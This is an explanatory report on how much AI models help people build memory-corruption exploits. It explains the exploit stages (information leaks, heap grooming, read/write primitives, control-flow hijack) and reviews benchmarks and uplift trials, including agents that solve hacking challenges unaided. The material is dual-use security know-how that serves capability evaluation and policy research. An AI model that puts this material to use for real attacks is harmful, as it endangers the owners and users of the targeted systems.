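# How much AI assistance helps people build memory-corruption exploits

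## What an exploit writer builds, stage by stage

A memory-corruption exploit is an input, or a small program, that uses a mistake in how software handles memory to make the software do something its owner never allowed, such as running an attacker's instructions. Most of these mistakes occur in C and C++, where the programmer must keep track of which memory is in use. Attackers have exploited them since at least the Morris Worm of 1988. Security testers, software makers, governments and criminals all write such exploits, and some exploit writers now use AI models. How much the models help depends on what the work involves.

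### A row of slots

A program's memory is like a long row of numbered slots. The program requests a slot when it needs to store something and gives it back when it has finished. A separate piece of software, the allocator, picks the slot. Memory that a program requests and returns in this way is called the heap. This description is almost literally true of the Linux kernel, which divides its heap into runs of equal-sized slots, as *Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains.

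An overflow happens when the program writes more data into slot 4 than it can hold, and the excess spills into slot 5. A use-after-free happens when the program frees slot 4 but keeps its address. The allocator then gives slot 4 to another part of the program, and any code that uses the old address reads or changes that part's data.

On its own, either bug may crash the program or do nothing visible. The exploit writer wants to turn it into a *primitive*, a dependable ability such as reading or writing chosen memory. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI models on 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. It divides exploitation into 16 separately checked abilities, ranked from running the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice. Lee and Brumley object to counting a crash as success, because a crash and a working exploit call for different skills.

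### Understanding, crashing, testing

An exploit writer starts with whatever describes the bug, such as source code, a bug report or a patch. A patch is especially useful for an *n-day*, a vulnerability that is public and patched but still present on systems that haven't been updated, because it points to the faulty lines. This stage should establish which slot the program mishandles, how much of the stray data the writer controls, and when. Mistakes here can go unnoticed, and a writer who misreads the cause may spend weeks on a bug that yields nothing or abandon a valuable one.

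The writer then turns that account into a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the bug. It usually causes a crash but doesn't yet give the writer control of the program. Even this step is hard for some bugs. Lee and Brumley found that errors in V8's compiler rarely cause a crash that ordinary detectors could catch, because the compiler silently emits wrong machine code.

The writer next builds a test system, because a crash on one machine is of little use until it can be repeated. The system contains the exact vulnerable version, its libraries and a debugger, giving the writer a copy of the target to break, inspect and reset at will. Small differences, such as a newer library, can shift the memory layout enough to stop a working exploit, so Lee and Brumley froze every dependency at a fixed date. For *ExploitGym*, a larger set of 898 exploitation tasks, Wang, Schiller and colleagues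 (2026) had to rebuild many programs that came in builds that halt at the first memory error. Such builds help people find bugs but make exploitation impossible.

### The leak

A *mitigation* is a defence that makes a bug harder to exploit. The one that shapes most exploits is address randomisation, which moves whole regions of memory to new places each time the program starts. In the slot picture, the numbering now begins at some large number that nobody outside the program knows, instead of 1. An attacker who wants to change the slot that holds the password check therefore doesn't know its number.

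An *information leak* is a primitive that reveals memory contents, usually addresses the exploit needs later. The writer triggers a bug that makes the program read too far, or read a slot of memory after it has been reassigned, and tries to obtain a real address. Items within a memory region tend to stay the same distance apart, so the writer can often calculate many other addresses from that one.

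The stage fails if the program never sends the stray data anywhere the writer can see it, or if the address comes from the wrong region. *SoK*, a survey of memory defences by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, separates knowledge of where code lies from knowledge of where data lies, and notes that overwriting a single pointer to code may require both. ExploitBench likewise scores leaks from the main program, its standard library and its stack (the region that tracks which function is running) as three different abilities.

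### Grooming the heap

*Heap grooming* means arranging the program's dynamically allocated memory so that the bug damages the intended object. For example, if an overflow in slot 4 always damages slot 5, the exploit writer needs slot 5 to hold a useful object, such as one containing the address of a function that the program will soon run.

The exploit writer cannot control the allocator directly. *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (Heelan, Melham and Kroening, 2018) describes the work as making and filling holes in the heap, using only the side effects of the program's normal actions. Creating a user account might take three slots, and deleting one might release three. If the writer needs only one of the three allocations, the other two are what the paper calls noise, and they can land exactly where the target object should go. The writer therefore works from a list of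 ordinary actions and their effects on the heap to get the right two objects next to each other.

Other activity on the machine can take the reserved slot first. Some allocators also deliberately randomize where they place objects. Ben Hawkes's *An Introduction to Exploit Reliability* (Isosceles) gives the default allocators of Android and the iOS kernel as examples. With a use-after-free, the writer instead needs a chosen object to take the freed slot before anything else does.

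Leaking and grooming do not always come in this order. A leak may need a groomed heap, so that the adjacent slot contains something worth reading. More generally, Jacobs and colleagues point out that real exploits are iterative, using each new ability to gain a stronger one.

### From read and write to control

The first primitive is usually limited. It might change only a few bytes in one neighbouring slot. But if those bytes hold an address that the program will later read from or write to, changing them redirects those reads and writes. Once the exploit writer can do this repeatedly and reliably, they have *arbitrary read and write*, the ability to read or change memory at any address they choose.

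Hardened targets restrict which memory a corrupted object can reach. V8, for example, keeps its objects inside a sandbox, so corrupting one gives access to other memory in the sandbox but not to the rest of the process. ExploitBench scores reading and writing inside the sandbox one tier below reading and writing outside it.

With a write primitive and knowledge of where code is in memory, the exploit writer can attempt a *control-flow hijack*, which makes the program run instructions they choose. Modern systems generally block the execution of memory that holds data, so attackers chain together pieces of code already in the program. Other mitigations check where the program is about to jump, or place a secret value on the stack and stop the program if that value has been overwritten. Any of these mitigations can prevent a hijack even when the writer has excellent access to memory. Some exploits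 skip the hijack and instead change data that determines what a user is allowed to do.

ExploitGym tests whether a hijack worked by hiding a string that only code with higher privileges can read. This method comes from *capture-the-flag challenges* (CTFs), security exercises that participants solve by recovering a hidden string. The CTF category for memory corruption is called "pwn". Many exploit writers learn from CTFs, but Wang and colleagues observe that these challenges mostly use artificial bugs in fairly small programs.

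### Packaging and reliability

In the last stage, the writer turns an exploit that has worked once on their own machine into one that another person can run on another machine, ideally without leaving a crashed program behind. An exploit that is 90% reliable fails one time in ten. The Isosceles essay attributes failures to unexpected conditions, such as a different heap arrangement or a system call that behaves differently, and says that professionals do most reliability work in secret.

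How reliable an exploit can be depends partly on the bug. Evans (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero, noted that a favourable bug can allow nearly 100% reliability. AI assistance is hard to measure at this stage because the work varies so much in difficulty. Checking versions, writing installation scripts and running a thousand trials is routine, but fixing a failed trial may require grooming the heap again.

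### Why leaks and grooming became the skilled core

Leaks became central to exploit writing only once operating systems applied address randomisation properly. The Black Hat conference talk *The Info Leak Era on Software Exploitation* (2012) presented leaks as the current way to defeat randomisation. NCC Group's *Research Insights* (2015) reported that exploit writers largely accepted leaks as the most important part of a successful attack.

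Heelan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that experts mostly groomed the heap by hand, after studying both the allocator and how the target used it. Little of that knowledge was in textbooks. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* describes a community that rarely writes down its concepts and folk theorems.

Experts at this skill are often wrong about it, and programs could already do part of the work before language models arrived. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had built an average of 24 complete Linux kernel exploits each, then tested their advice on 17 real vulnerabilities. Seven of the 11 thought that one popular method of preparing the heap helped with every type of bug, but it helped only with overflows and other out-of-bounds access, and could make use-after-free exploits less reliable. Heelan and colleagues let exploit writers mark a layout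 problem and leave it to a program, which tried semi-random sequences of actions, looking for one that would put the two objects side by side. The search often succeeded, though they assumed a predictable allocator and a known starting state.

Many bugs can be exploited without leaking addresses or grooming the heap. Logic flaws, such as a server treating part of a web request as a command, require neither. According to the Isosceles essay, such flaws are common on the US government's lists of the most exploited vulnerabilities. Even the Linux kernel has exceptions. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, whose exploit ran unmodified on most major Linux distributions and didn't have to win a race against other processes. An AI-assisted exploit for such a bug, however serious its consequences, is weak evidence about whether AI can help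 with leaks or grooming.

### Working alone, with a chat assistant, or through an agent

An unaided exploit writer reads the code, runs the debugger and writes every test, perhaps with conventional tools such as Heelan's search program. A *chat assistant* is a model that answers questions while the person runs the tools. The person pastes in a function or a crash report and gets back an explanation or some code to try.

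An *agent* is a model that runs commands, reads the results and continues by itself. In ExploitBench, it could run shell commands, read and write files, and submit attempts for grading, with one action per turn for up to 300 turns. The *operator* is the person who directs an agent, checks its work and steps in when it is stuck. A test without an operator can show that a model can do a task alone, but it does not measure *uplift*, the change in a person's success or speed caused by AI access.

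One case shows how hard it can be to separate the model's work from the person's. *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research* (Oh, 2026) compares Oh's own browser exploit with one that the same model built alone in a test by Anthropic, which sells the model. In Anthropic's test, the model had about 350 attempts against a cut-down JavaScript engine from Firefox. Oh worked with the model interactively for weeks. In both cases the model went from a leak to arbitrary read and write and then to code execution. Oh says he supplied direction and the "how" came from the model. But by his own account he was also present for the weeks of debugging heap layouts and tuning, and he doesn't estimate how long he would have needed without the model.

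### Two rival answers

On one view, AI mainly speeds up the stages around the primitive: reading code, reproducing the crash, setting up tests and packaging the result, while the person still has to find the leak and groom the heap. ExploitBench's results for the eight models then on public release fit this view fairly well. Working alone in the standard set-up, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 bugs and built primitives inside the V8 sandbox for 12, but did not get outside the sandbox on any. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 27, built primitives for 13 and got outside the sandbox on 2.

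The other answer is that AI also builds the primitive. In the same test, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that wasn't publicly available at the time, got outside the sandbox on 21 bugs and ran its own code on 18. (Anthropic provided the access, and Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, which sells security testing.) Weaker models may also be capable of more than their first attempts suggest. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) used software to restart MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with downloadable weights, whenever it kept giving up. On the 21 bugs that Mythos had fully exploited, the share of the ladder's abilities that MiMo gained across three runs rose from 32.4% to 67.0%.

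Those results are all for AI working alone, and the two answers imply different outcomes for people who use it. If AI mainly speeds up the surrounding stages, an expert who uses it should reach the crash sooner but take as long as usual on the leak, and a beginner should get stuck there. If AI also builds the primitive, getting from the crash to arbitrary read and write should take less time too, and some people who have never groomed a heap should manage it.

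## How to measure what AI assistance adds

To test either prediction, researchers have to compare work done with AI to the same work done without it. They can measure the difference in several ways, and one trial can show a large gain on one measure and none on another.

### Completion, speed and human hours

The simplest measure is the difference in completion rate with and without AI. If 20 of 40 people (50%) finish an exploit unaided and 26 of 40 (65%) finish with AI, the gain is 15 percentage points. The measure works well for beginners, many of whom would not finish without AI, but poorly for experts who would have finished anyway.

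For experts, the ratio of time taken is more useful. It is the hours a job takes without AI divided by the hours it takes with AI, so an exploit that drops from 30 hours to 20 gives a ratio of 1.5. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, draw a similar line between "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. (They work at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini model they tested.)

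Human hours saved are the hours a person would have spent unaided, minus the hours they spend with AI. With a chat assistant, this measure closely tracks the time ratio, because the person is at the keyboard throughout. An agent, however, can save human hours even when the job takes longer. Suppose an expert would take 30 hours alone, but an agent takes 40 hours, and its operator spends 5 of those directing and checking it. The job takes 10 hours longer but needs 25 fewer human hours. An attacker racing to use an n-day before people install the patch cares about the elapsed time, while a company that employs exploit writers may care more about the human hours saved.

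The weak point of this measure is the unaided time, which is a guess unless somebody does the work without AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, took 5,305 records of coding-agent sessions by seven of its own technical staff and used an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

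It is an upper bound because people take on different work once they have an agent. Epoch AI, a research group, says that engineers without AI would build less, or build something else, rather than reproduce the same output by hand. An exploit writer with an agent might use it on twenty bugs when they would otherwise have picked the best two. The other eighteen might have taken hundreds of hours by hand, but the writer would not have done that work. METR (2026) puts the measures in order: uplift on the tasks people did before AI is at most the uplift in the value of their work, which is at most the uplift on the tasks they do now.

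### Why a trial needs three arms

A full trial has one group of people working without AI, another group working with it, and a set of runs in which the AI works alone. Comparing the two groups of people shows how much the AI helps them (the uplift). Comparing people who have AI with the AI alone shows what the person adds, which may be zero or negative. Comparing the AI alone with people who don't have it shows whether the AI could replace them.

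In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices hard written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. However, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which shows that the novices weren't getting everything they could from the models. A trial that compared only the two groups of novices would have missed this.

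The closest equivalent in hacking comes from Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), who reran a trial by the research institute RAND in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In the original trial, people with 2025 chat assistants mostly failed the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, running 2026 models, and it solved each one in under an hour, with a person stepping in only when a process hung. The rerun changed the models and the way of using them as well as removing the participant, so it doesn't show that the people in the trial held the AI back. A proper third arm, with the AI working alone, would have needed the 2025 models. For Oh's browser exploit, there is an AI-alone run for comparison but no unaided time, so nobody can work out his uplift.

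A study also has to define "alone." Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies and found that some gave the control group basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. For exploit writing, a sensible control group has a debugger, a search engine and the usual scripts, because people would use AI in addition to those tools. Members of the control group can also cheat by using a chatbot, which is easier than getting hold of the experimental drug in a drug trial. And the AI can change during the study. One interviewee, who was planning a hacking study, noticed that the same model had started refusing many more requests.

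Skill at using AI matters too. Another interviewee expected a complete newcomer to AI to show little uplift at first but to do better after six months of practice. A trial of exploit writers who have never directed an agent could therefore underestimate what they would gain with practice.

### The stage that doesn't get faster

None of these comparisons shows which part of the work AI speeds up. For that, researchers need times for each stage. Let *f*ᵢ be a stage's share of the unaided time and *s*ᵢ the factor by which AI speeds that stage up. The overall speed-up is then

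S = 1 / Σ(*f*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. The sum is the fraction of the original time that remains.

A hypothetical exploit takes 100 hours to build without AI assistance. The information leak and heap grooming take 45 of those hours, and reading code, reproducing the crash, setting up tests and packaging take the other 55.

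| What changes | Other stages (hours) | Leak and grooming (hours) | Total (hours) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 45 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Other stages 10 times faster | 5.5 | 45 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| Other stages take no time at all | 0 | 45 | 45 | 2.22 |
| Leak and grooming twice as fast, nothing else | 55 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 1.29 |
| Both: 10 times and twice as fast | 5.5 | 22.5 | 28 | 3.57 |
| Other stages 10 times faster, but bad advice adds 15 hours to leak and grooming | 5.5 | 60 | 65.5 | 1.53 |

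Speeding up more than half the work tenfold makes the writer slightly less than twice as fast overall. As long as the other 45 hours of work still take 45 hours, S can't exceed 2.22, however much the AI speeds up the rest.

This gives a partial test of the two rival answers. If somebody finished this exploit more than 2.22 times as fast with AI, the AI must have saved time on the leak or the grooming, because the other stages can't account for a gain that large. A smaller gain would leave the question open. For example, a speed-up of 2 could come from the other stages alone or from AI making every stage twice as fast, and we would need the time spent on each stage to tell which.

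Researchers have to measure each stage's share of the time in unaided work. After the tenfold gain, leaking and grooming take 45 of the remaining 50.5 hours, or 89%. A researcher who timed only exploit writers using AI would think that these two stages took nearly all the time without AI too.

Real exploit work also doesn't divide as neatly into stages as the table suggests. Writers go back and forth between stages, and an hour of grooming includes plenty of running the program and reading the debugger. If those tasks took 20 of the 45 hours, AI could save many of those 20 hours without ever working out a heap layout. Whether this counts as help with grooming depends on how the researcher labels the time. Rodriguez and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to identify the costliest phases of whole cyberattacks. They combined timelines from real breaches with experts' estimates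 of relative cost, and they describe such costs as subjective and dependent on context.

Coding provides a real example of the same arithmetic. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still estimates that the researchers' uplift is above 2, if a line of code is worth as much as before and standard economic assumptions hold, though some of his colleagues disagree.

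The formula doesn't work for a person who can't do one of the stages without AI. A beginner who can't groom the heap alone has no unaided time to divide by, so the completion rate is the only usable measure for them.

### When only the finishers count

Trials often report average times for only the people who finished, since nobody else has a finishing time. This can make a helpful tool look harmful. For example, a trial might have six people in each arm, with the same mix of skill, and an eight-hour limit. In the control arm, two strong participants finish in 4 hours each and four weaker ones run out of time. In the AI arm, the two strong participants finish in 2 hours each and the four weaker ones in 7. The average among finishers rises from 4 hours to 5.3, even though both strong and weak participants did better with AI.

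Averaging only the people who finished is misleading because weaker participants enter the average only when they have AI. One fix is to count everyone and assign the full eight hours to those who ran out of time. The average is then 6.7 hours without AI and 5.3 hours with it. Even that understates the gain, because the four people who ran out of time would have needed more than eight hours. A better method is to report how many people in each arm had finished by each hour. After seven hours, two people in the control arm and all six in the AI arm had finished.

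The RAND trial reports both kinds of figure. The time ratios in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) are for participants who completed a challenge, so this bias could affect those ratios.

Researchers can avoid the bias altogether by choosing a task that participants can keep improving on until time runs out. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. That ratio compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either adds to unaided work. But the design would suit exploit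 writing, where a researcher could record every hour whether each person had achieved a crash, a leak, a limited write, or arbitrary read and write.

### How little forty people can show

Suppose a trial has 40 people in each arm and about half of them finish. The standard error of the difference in completion rates is √(0.5 × 0.5/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 0.11. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

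The 15-point gain in the earlier example, from 20 finishers to 26, is therefore compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 36. This result is "not statistically significant", which people often misread as evidence that AI made no difference. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true gain is at least around 30 points.

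Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, and reducing it to 10 points would take about 190 in each arm. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Split evenly between two arms, 110 people give a margin of about 19 points. Experienced exploit writers are rarer and cost more than most participants, so a trial of experts will probably be smaller.

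A study can use fewer participants if each person works both with and without AI, as 48 people did in a reverse-engineering experiment by the French research centre EURECOM and two universities. This removes much of the noise from differences in skill. It requires two tasks of similar difficulty, because someone who has already exploited a bug knows how to do it again.

Very hard tasks cause a different problem. If nobody in either arm finishes, the measured uplift is zero, even if AI helped everyone in one arm get much further. With 40 failures out of 40, the true success rate could still be about 7%, and a few successes may be all an attacker needs. Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the steps within a task. In exploit writing, the leak and the first write are natural steps to score.

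### What developers believed and what the clock showed

Exploit writers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them may be unreliable, though they would be much cheaper to collect. The best-known evidence of this problem comes from ordinary programming. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. METR (2026) restates the finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval from 2% to 39% longer). On average, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, misjudging its effect by 40 percentage points.

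That slowdown is now a dated result. It comes from 16 developers using the tools of early 2025, and it was unusual even then. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews earlier controlled experiments and reports that most found faster work with AI, while a few found no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking the AI's output. The paper is about a rollout at Microsoft, which sells one of the tools involved.

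METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the first study, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

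METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the study was losing the people and tasks that had the most to gain from AI. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours alone. The trial also had finisher bias, because some participants left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers using agents also struggled to record their hours, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

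A trial of exploit writers would probably have the same problem, especially with the tedious work of tuning heap layouts. METR's results can't replace such a trial because, although exploit writers also read code and write tests, nobody in METR's experiments had to find an information leak or groom a heap.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile kept rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public output for two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

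A practitioner's account is still useful. It can show what AI did and where it failed, and a log of when each stage began and ended is real evidence. The weak part is the estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, because the practitioner has usually never exploited that bug unaided. Exploit writers are less able to make this estimate than most programmers, since two bugs that look alike can differ by weeks of work.

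### Estimating how long an expert would take

Tests of AI working alone also need human completion times, to show how hard the tasks are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

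AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it relied on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. The evidence is thinnest for long tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and AISI has few timed human attempts at any of them.

If the experts overestimated how long every task takes by 50%, every model's time horizon would be 50% too long, but the growth rate, which AISI put at one doubling every 4.7 months in February 2026, would stay the same. If they overestimated long tasks more than short ones, progress would look faster than it was.

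The suite has also become too easy. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, partly so that it can still measure a horizon. Even so, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. Twelve hours is also short for exploit writing, because working out a single heap layout can take longer.

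The tasks range from reverse engineering to attacks on websites, so the time horizon doesn't measure skill at leaks or grooming. It also doesn't measure uplift. An expert who hands a 12-hour task to an agent might save 11 hours or might spend 12 checking and repairing its work, and the model's time horizon would be the same in both cases.

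## What beginners gained in a randomised trial

AISI also commissioned a trial of uplift itself. RAND recruited 157 people to attempt hacking challenges, half of them with AI models and half without. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in May 2026. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither RAND nor AISI sells any of these models.

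RAND reports results for novices and for "technical" participants, a tier that included people with some cybersecurity background. It reports none for experienced exploit writers because AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level. Participants had eight hours, and those with AI used it as a chat assistant.

The challenges formed three "attack chains", in which a participant carries out an attack from beginning to end. A chain might involve finding a machine on a network, breaking into it through a flaw, and then taking over the administrator's account. Each chain was a series of questions, so RAND could see how far people got as well as whether they finished.

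### Who finished, and how fast

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI. RAND describes its uplift estimates as generally not statistically significant across the skill tiers.

Chance could easily produce gains of this size. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them, and an 18-point gain is a difference of seven people. With groups that small, the margin of error is about 22 points. The 13-point difference between the tiers' gains (18 and 5) is even weaker evidence, because its margin of error would be about 31 points.

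RAND suggests that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. Alternatively, many technical participants may already have been able to finish the easiest chain, leaving AI little room to help. They had plenty of room to improve on the harder chains, but didn't finish them even with the chat assistants of 2025.

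Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. A challenge that takes five hours unaided would take a novice about 2.3 hours with AI and a technical participant about 3.6. Neither speed-up is statistically significant. Both figures exclude people who didn't finish, so the real speed-up could be larger.

### Help in getting started and help in execution

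Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in the chains. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. "Execution" uplift would help them on every question, including the late ones.

To see why the distinction matters, suppose that 40% of novices without AI answer the first question in a chain, and 80% of those who reach each later question answer it. AI could help only with the first question, or a little with all of them.

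| | First question | Each later question | Finish a 4-question chain | Finish a 10-question chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Help in getting started | 75% | 80% | 38% | 10% |
| Help with every question | 47% | 94% | 39% | 27% |

On the short chain, both kinds of help nearly double the number of people who finish, so a researcher who counted only completions couldn't tell them apart. On the long chain, almost three times as many people finish with help on every question as with help getting started. RAND's results look more like the middle row, with a gain on the easiest chain and hardly any completions on the harder ones.

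Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, in *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, watched 37 beginners try to exploit 51 vulnerable programs. They write that beginners at memory corruption often struggle, become frustrated and quit, although there is plenty of teaching material online. A chat assistant could help them by explaining a confusing crash report or encouraging them to keep trying for another hour, without helping to build a leak or a heap layout.

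RAND's result weakly supports the view that AI mainly speeds up the stages around the primitive. A small gain on the later questions doesn't prove that AI was useless there, because the people who reached those questions may differ between the two arms, as with average times among finishers. If AI gets less able people past the first question, the two arms could have similar success rates on the second even if AI helps everyone who attempts it.

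It is also unclear how much of the early gain came from skill and how much from motivation. Someone who learns to read a debugger can use that knowledge on the next bug, but a beginner who only feels encouraged may work longer and still get stuck at the same place. RAND takes the possible role of motivation seriously enough to advise security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

### What refusals did to the result

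Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer a query. Of those, 40% (a fifth of the AI arm, or about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND says refusals made participants less efficient.

Refusals were part of the products a novice could buy in late 2025, so a trial of those products should include them. But the trial probably understates how much the same models could have helped if they had answered everything, and it may understate what an attacker would gain from a model with weaker safeguards.

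Refusals probably don't explain most of the failures on the harder chains, because half of the AI arm met no refusals and nearly everybody failed those chains. However, people who got stuck early may never have reached the questions that a model would refuse to answer.

Companies also change their safeguards between releases, so a new trial might find less uplift from a more capable model simply because that model refuses more often. To separate the effect of capability from that of refusals, researchers would need one arm with the model as sold and another with its safeguards switched off. Only the developer or a trusted tester could arrange the second arm.

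### Which challenges involved memory corruption

RAND says the challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. In its summary, it doesn't identify which, if any, involved memory corruption, or report separate results for the three kinds of work. The labels are too broad to tell, since "operating system exploitation" could mean corrupting the kernel's memory or exploiting a misconfigured file permission, and a "vulnerability" could be a heap overflow or a login page that accepts input it should reject.

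These results therefore can't show whether beginners with AI got from a crash to a leak, or from a leak to arbitrary read and write. People may have been able to finish the easiest chain without corrupting any memory. If one of the harder chains had a memory-corruption bug in the middle, the people who failed might have got stuck on it, or got stuck earlier and never seen it. It would be a mistake to cite the trial as evidence that AI doesn't help beginners with this kind of exploit, or to cite the 18 points as evidence that it does.

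RAND recommends that future studies concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. In memory corruption, the obvious candidates are leaks and heap grooming. Researchers could give every participant a working proof of concept and a finished test system, then start timing. That would remove most of the early questions on which RAND's novices gained the most, and any remaining uplift would come from work on the primitive.

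### The same challenges without the participants

A few months later, RAND reran its challenges with newer models. Sperisen and colleagues, who published the results in June 2026, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, using prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. Model fees for all the challenges totalled less than US$20.

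RAND recruited no new novices for the rerun and had no control group, so the rerun measured the agent's performance rather than how much it helped novices. The operators were RAND researchers who already knew the challenges and could recognise a hung process. A beginner might stop a run too soon or leave a hung one running.

RAND nevertheless concludes that people without any cyber expertise can now solve these challenges in less than an hour, provided they can install Claude Code. This prediction is reasonable, because a novice who hands over the whole task and leaves the agent alone should do about as well as the agent. But novices don't always leave it alone, and in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues they often did worse than the models they used. Success is also easy to recognise in a CTF, whereas on a real target a beginner may have to judge whether the agent's report of a break-in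 is true.

RAND saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. At least one attempt therefore didn't start from a clean machine, and its time and cost understate what the whole job would take. RAND treats this as a warning that agents could quickly exploit systems that were only partly repaired after an earlier attack.

Even so, the rerun shows that the trial's failures are a poor guide to what a beginner could do now. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains in late 2025, but by April 2026 a product on general sale could solve them for a few dollars. The failures reflect the limits of the chat assistants of 2025 and how people used them. The distinction between starting and execution may also be out of date. When an agent carries out every step, the beginner's main hurdle is installing it, and RAND notes that a chatbot can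 help with that.

The rerun gives slightly more evidence about memory corruption than the trial does. The agent solved every challenge, so it must have handled any leak or heap grooming they required. If they required neither, its success is not evidence that it has those skills.

Forescout, which sells security products, also tested AI working alone, with similar results. It reports that 93% of the models it tested had failed at exploit development a year earlier, while half could now produce working exploits. It considers the two most capable, Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, accessible to inexperienced attackers because they didn't need complex prompts. Like RAND, Forescout inferred this from what the models did and didn't test inexperienced people using them.

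### No trial yet with 2026 models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of how much 2026 models help people hack. Some competitions have produced data on people using AI, such as the Hack The Box results described in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), but nobody randomised those teams.

The newest models in RAND's trial date from about August 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time for the time horizon at 4.7 months, replacing a November 2025 estimate of eight months. If growth had continued from August 2025 to December 2026, the tasks within reach would have become about four times as long at the slower rate and about ten times as long at the faster rate.

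On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that in its latest test two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

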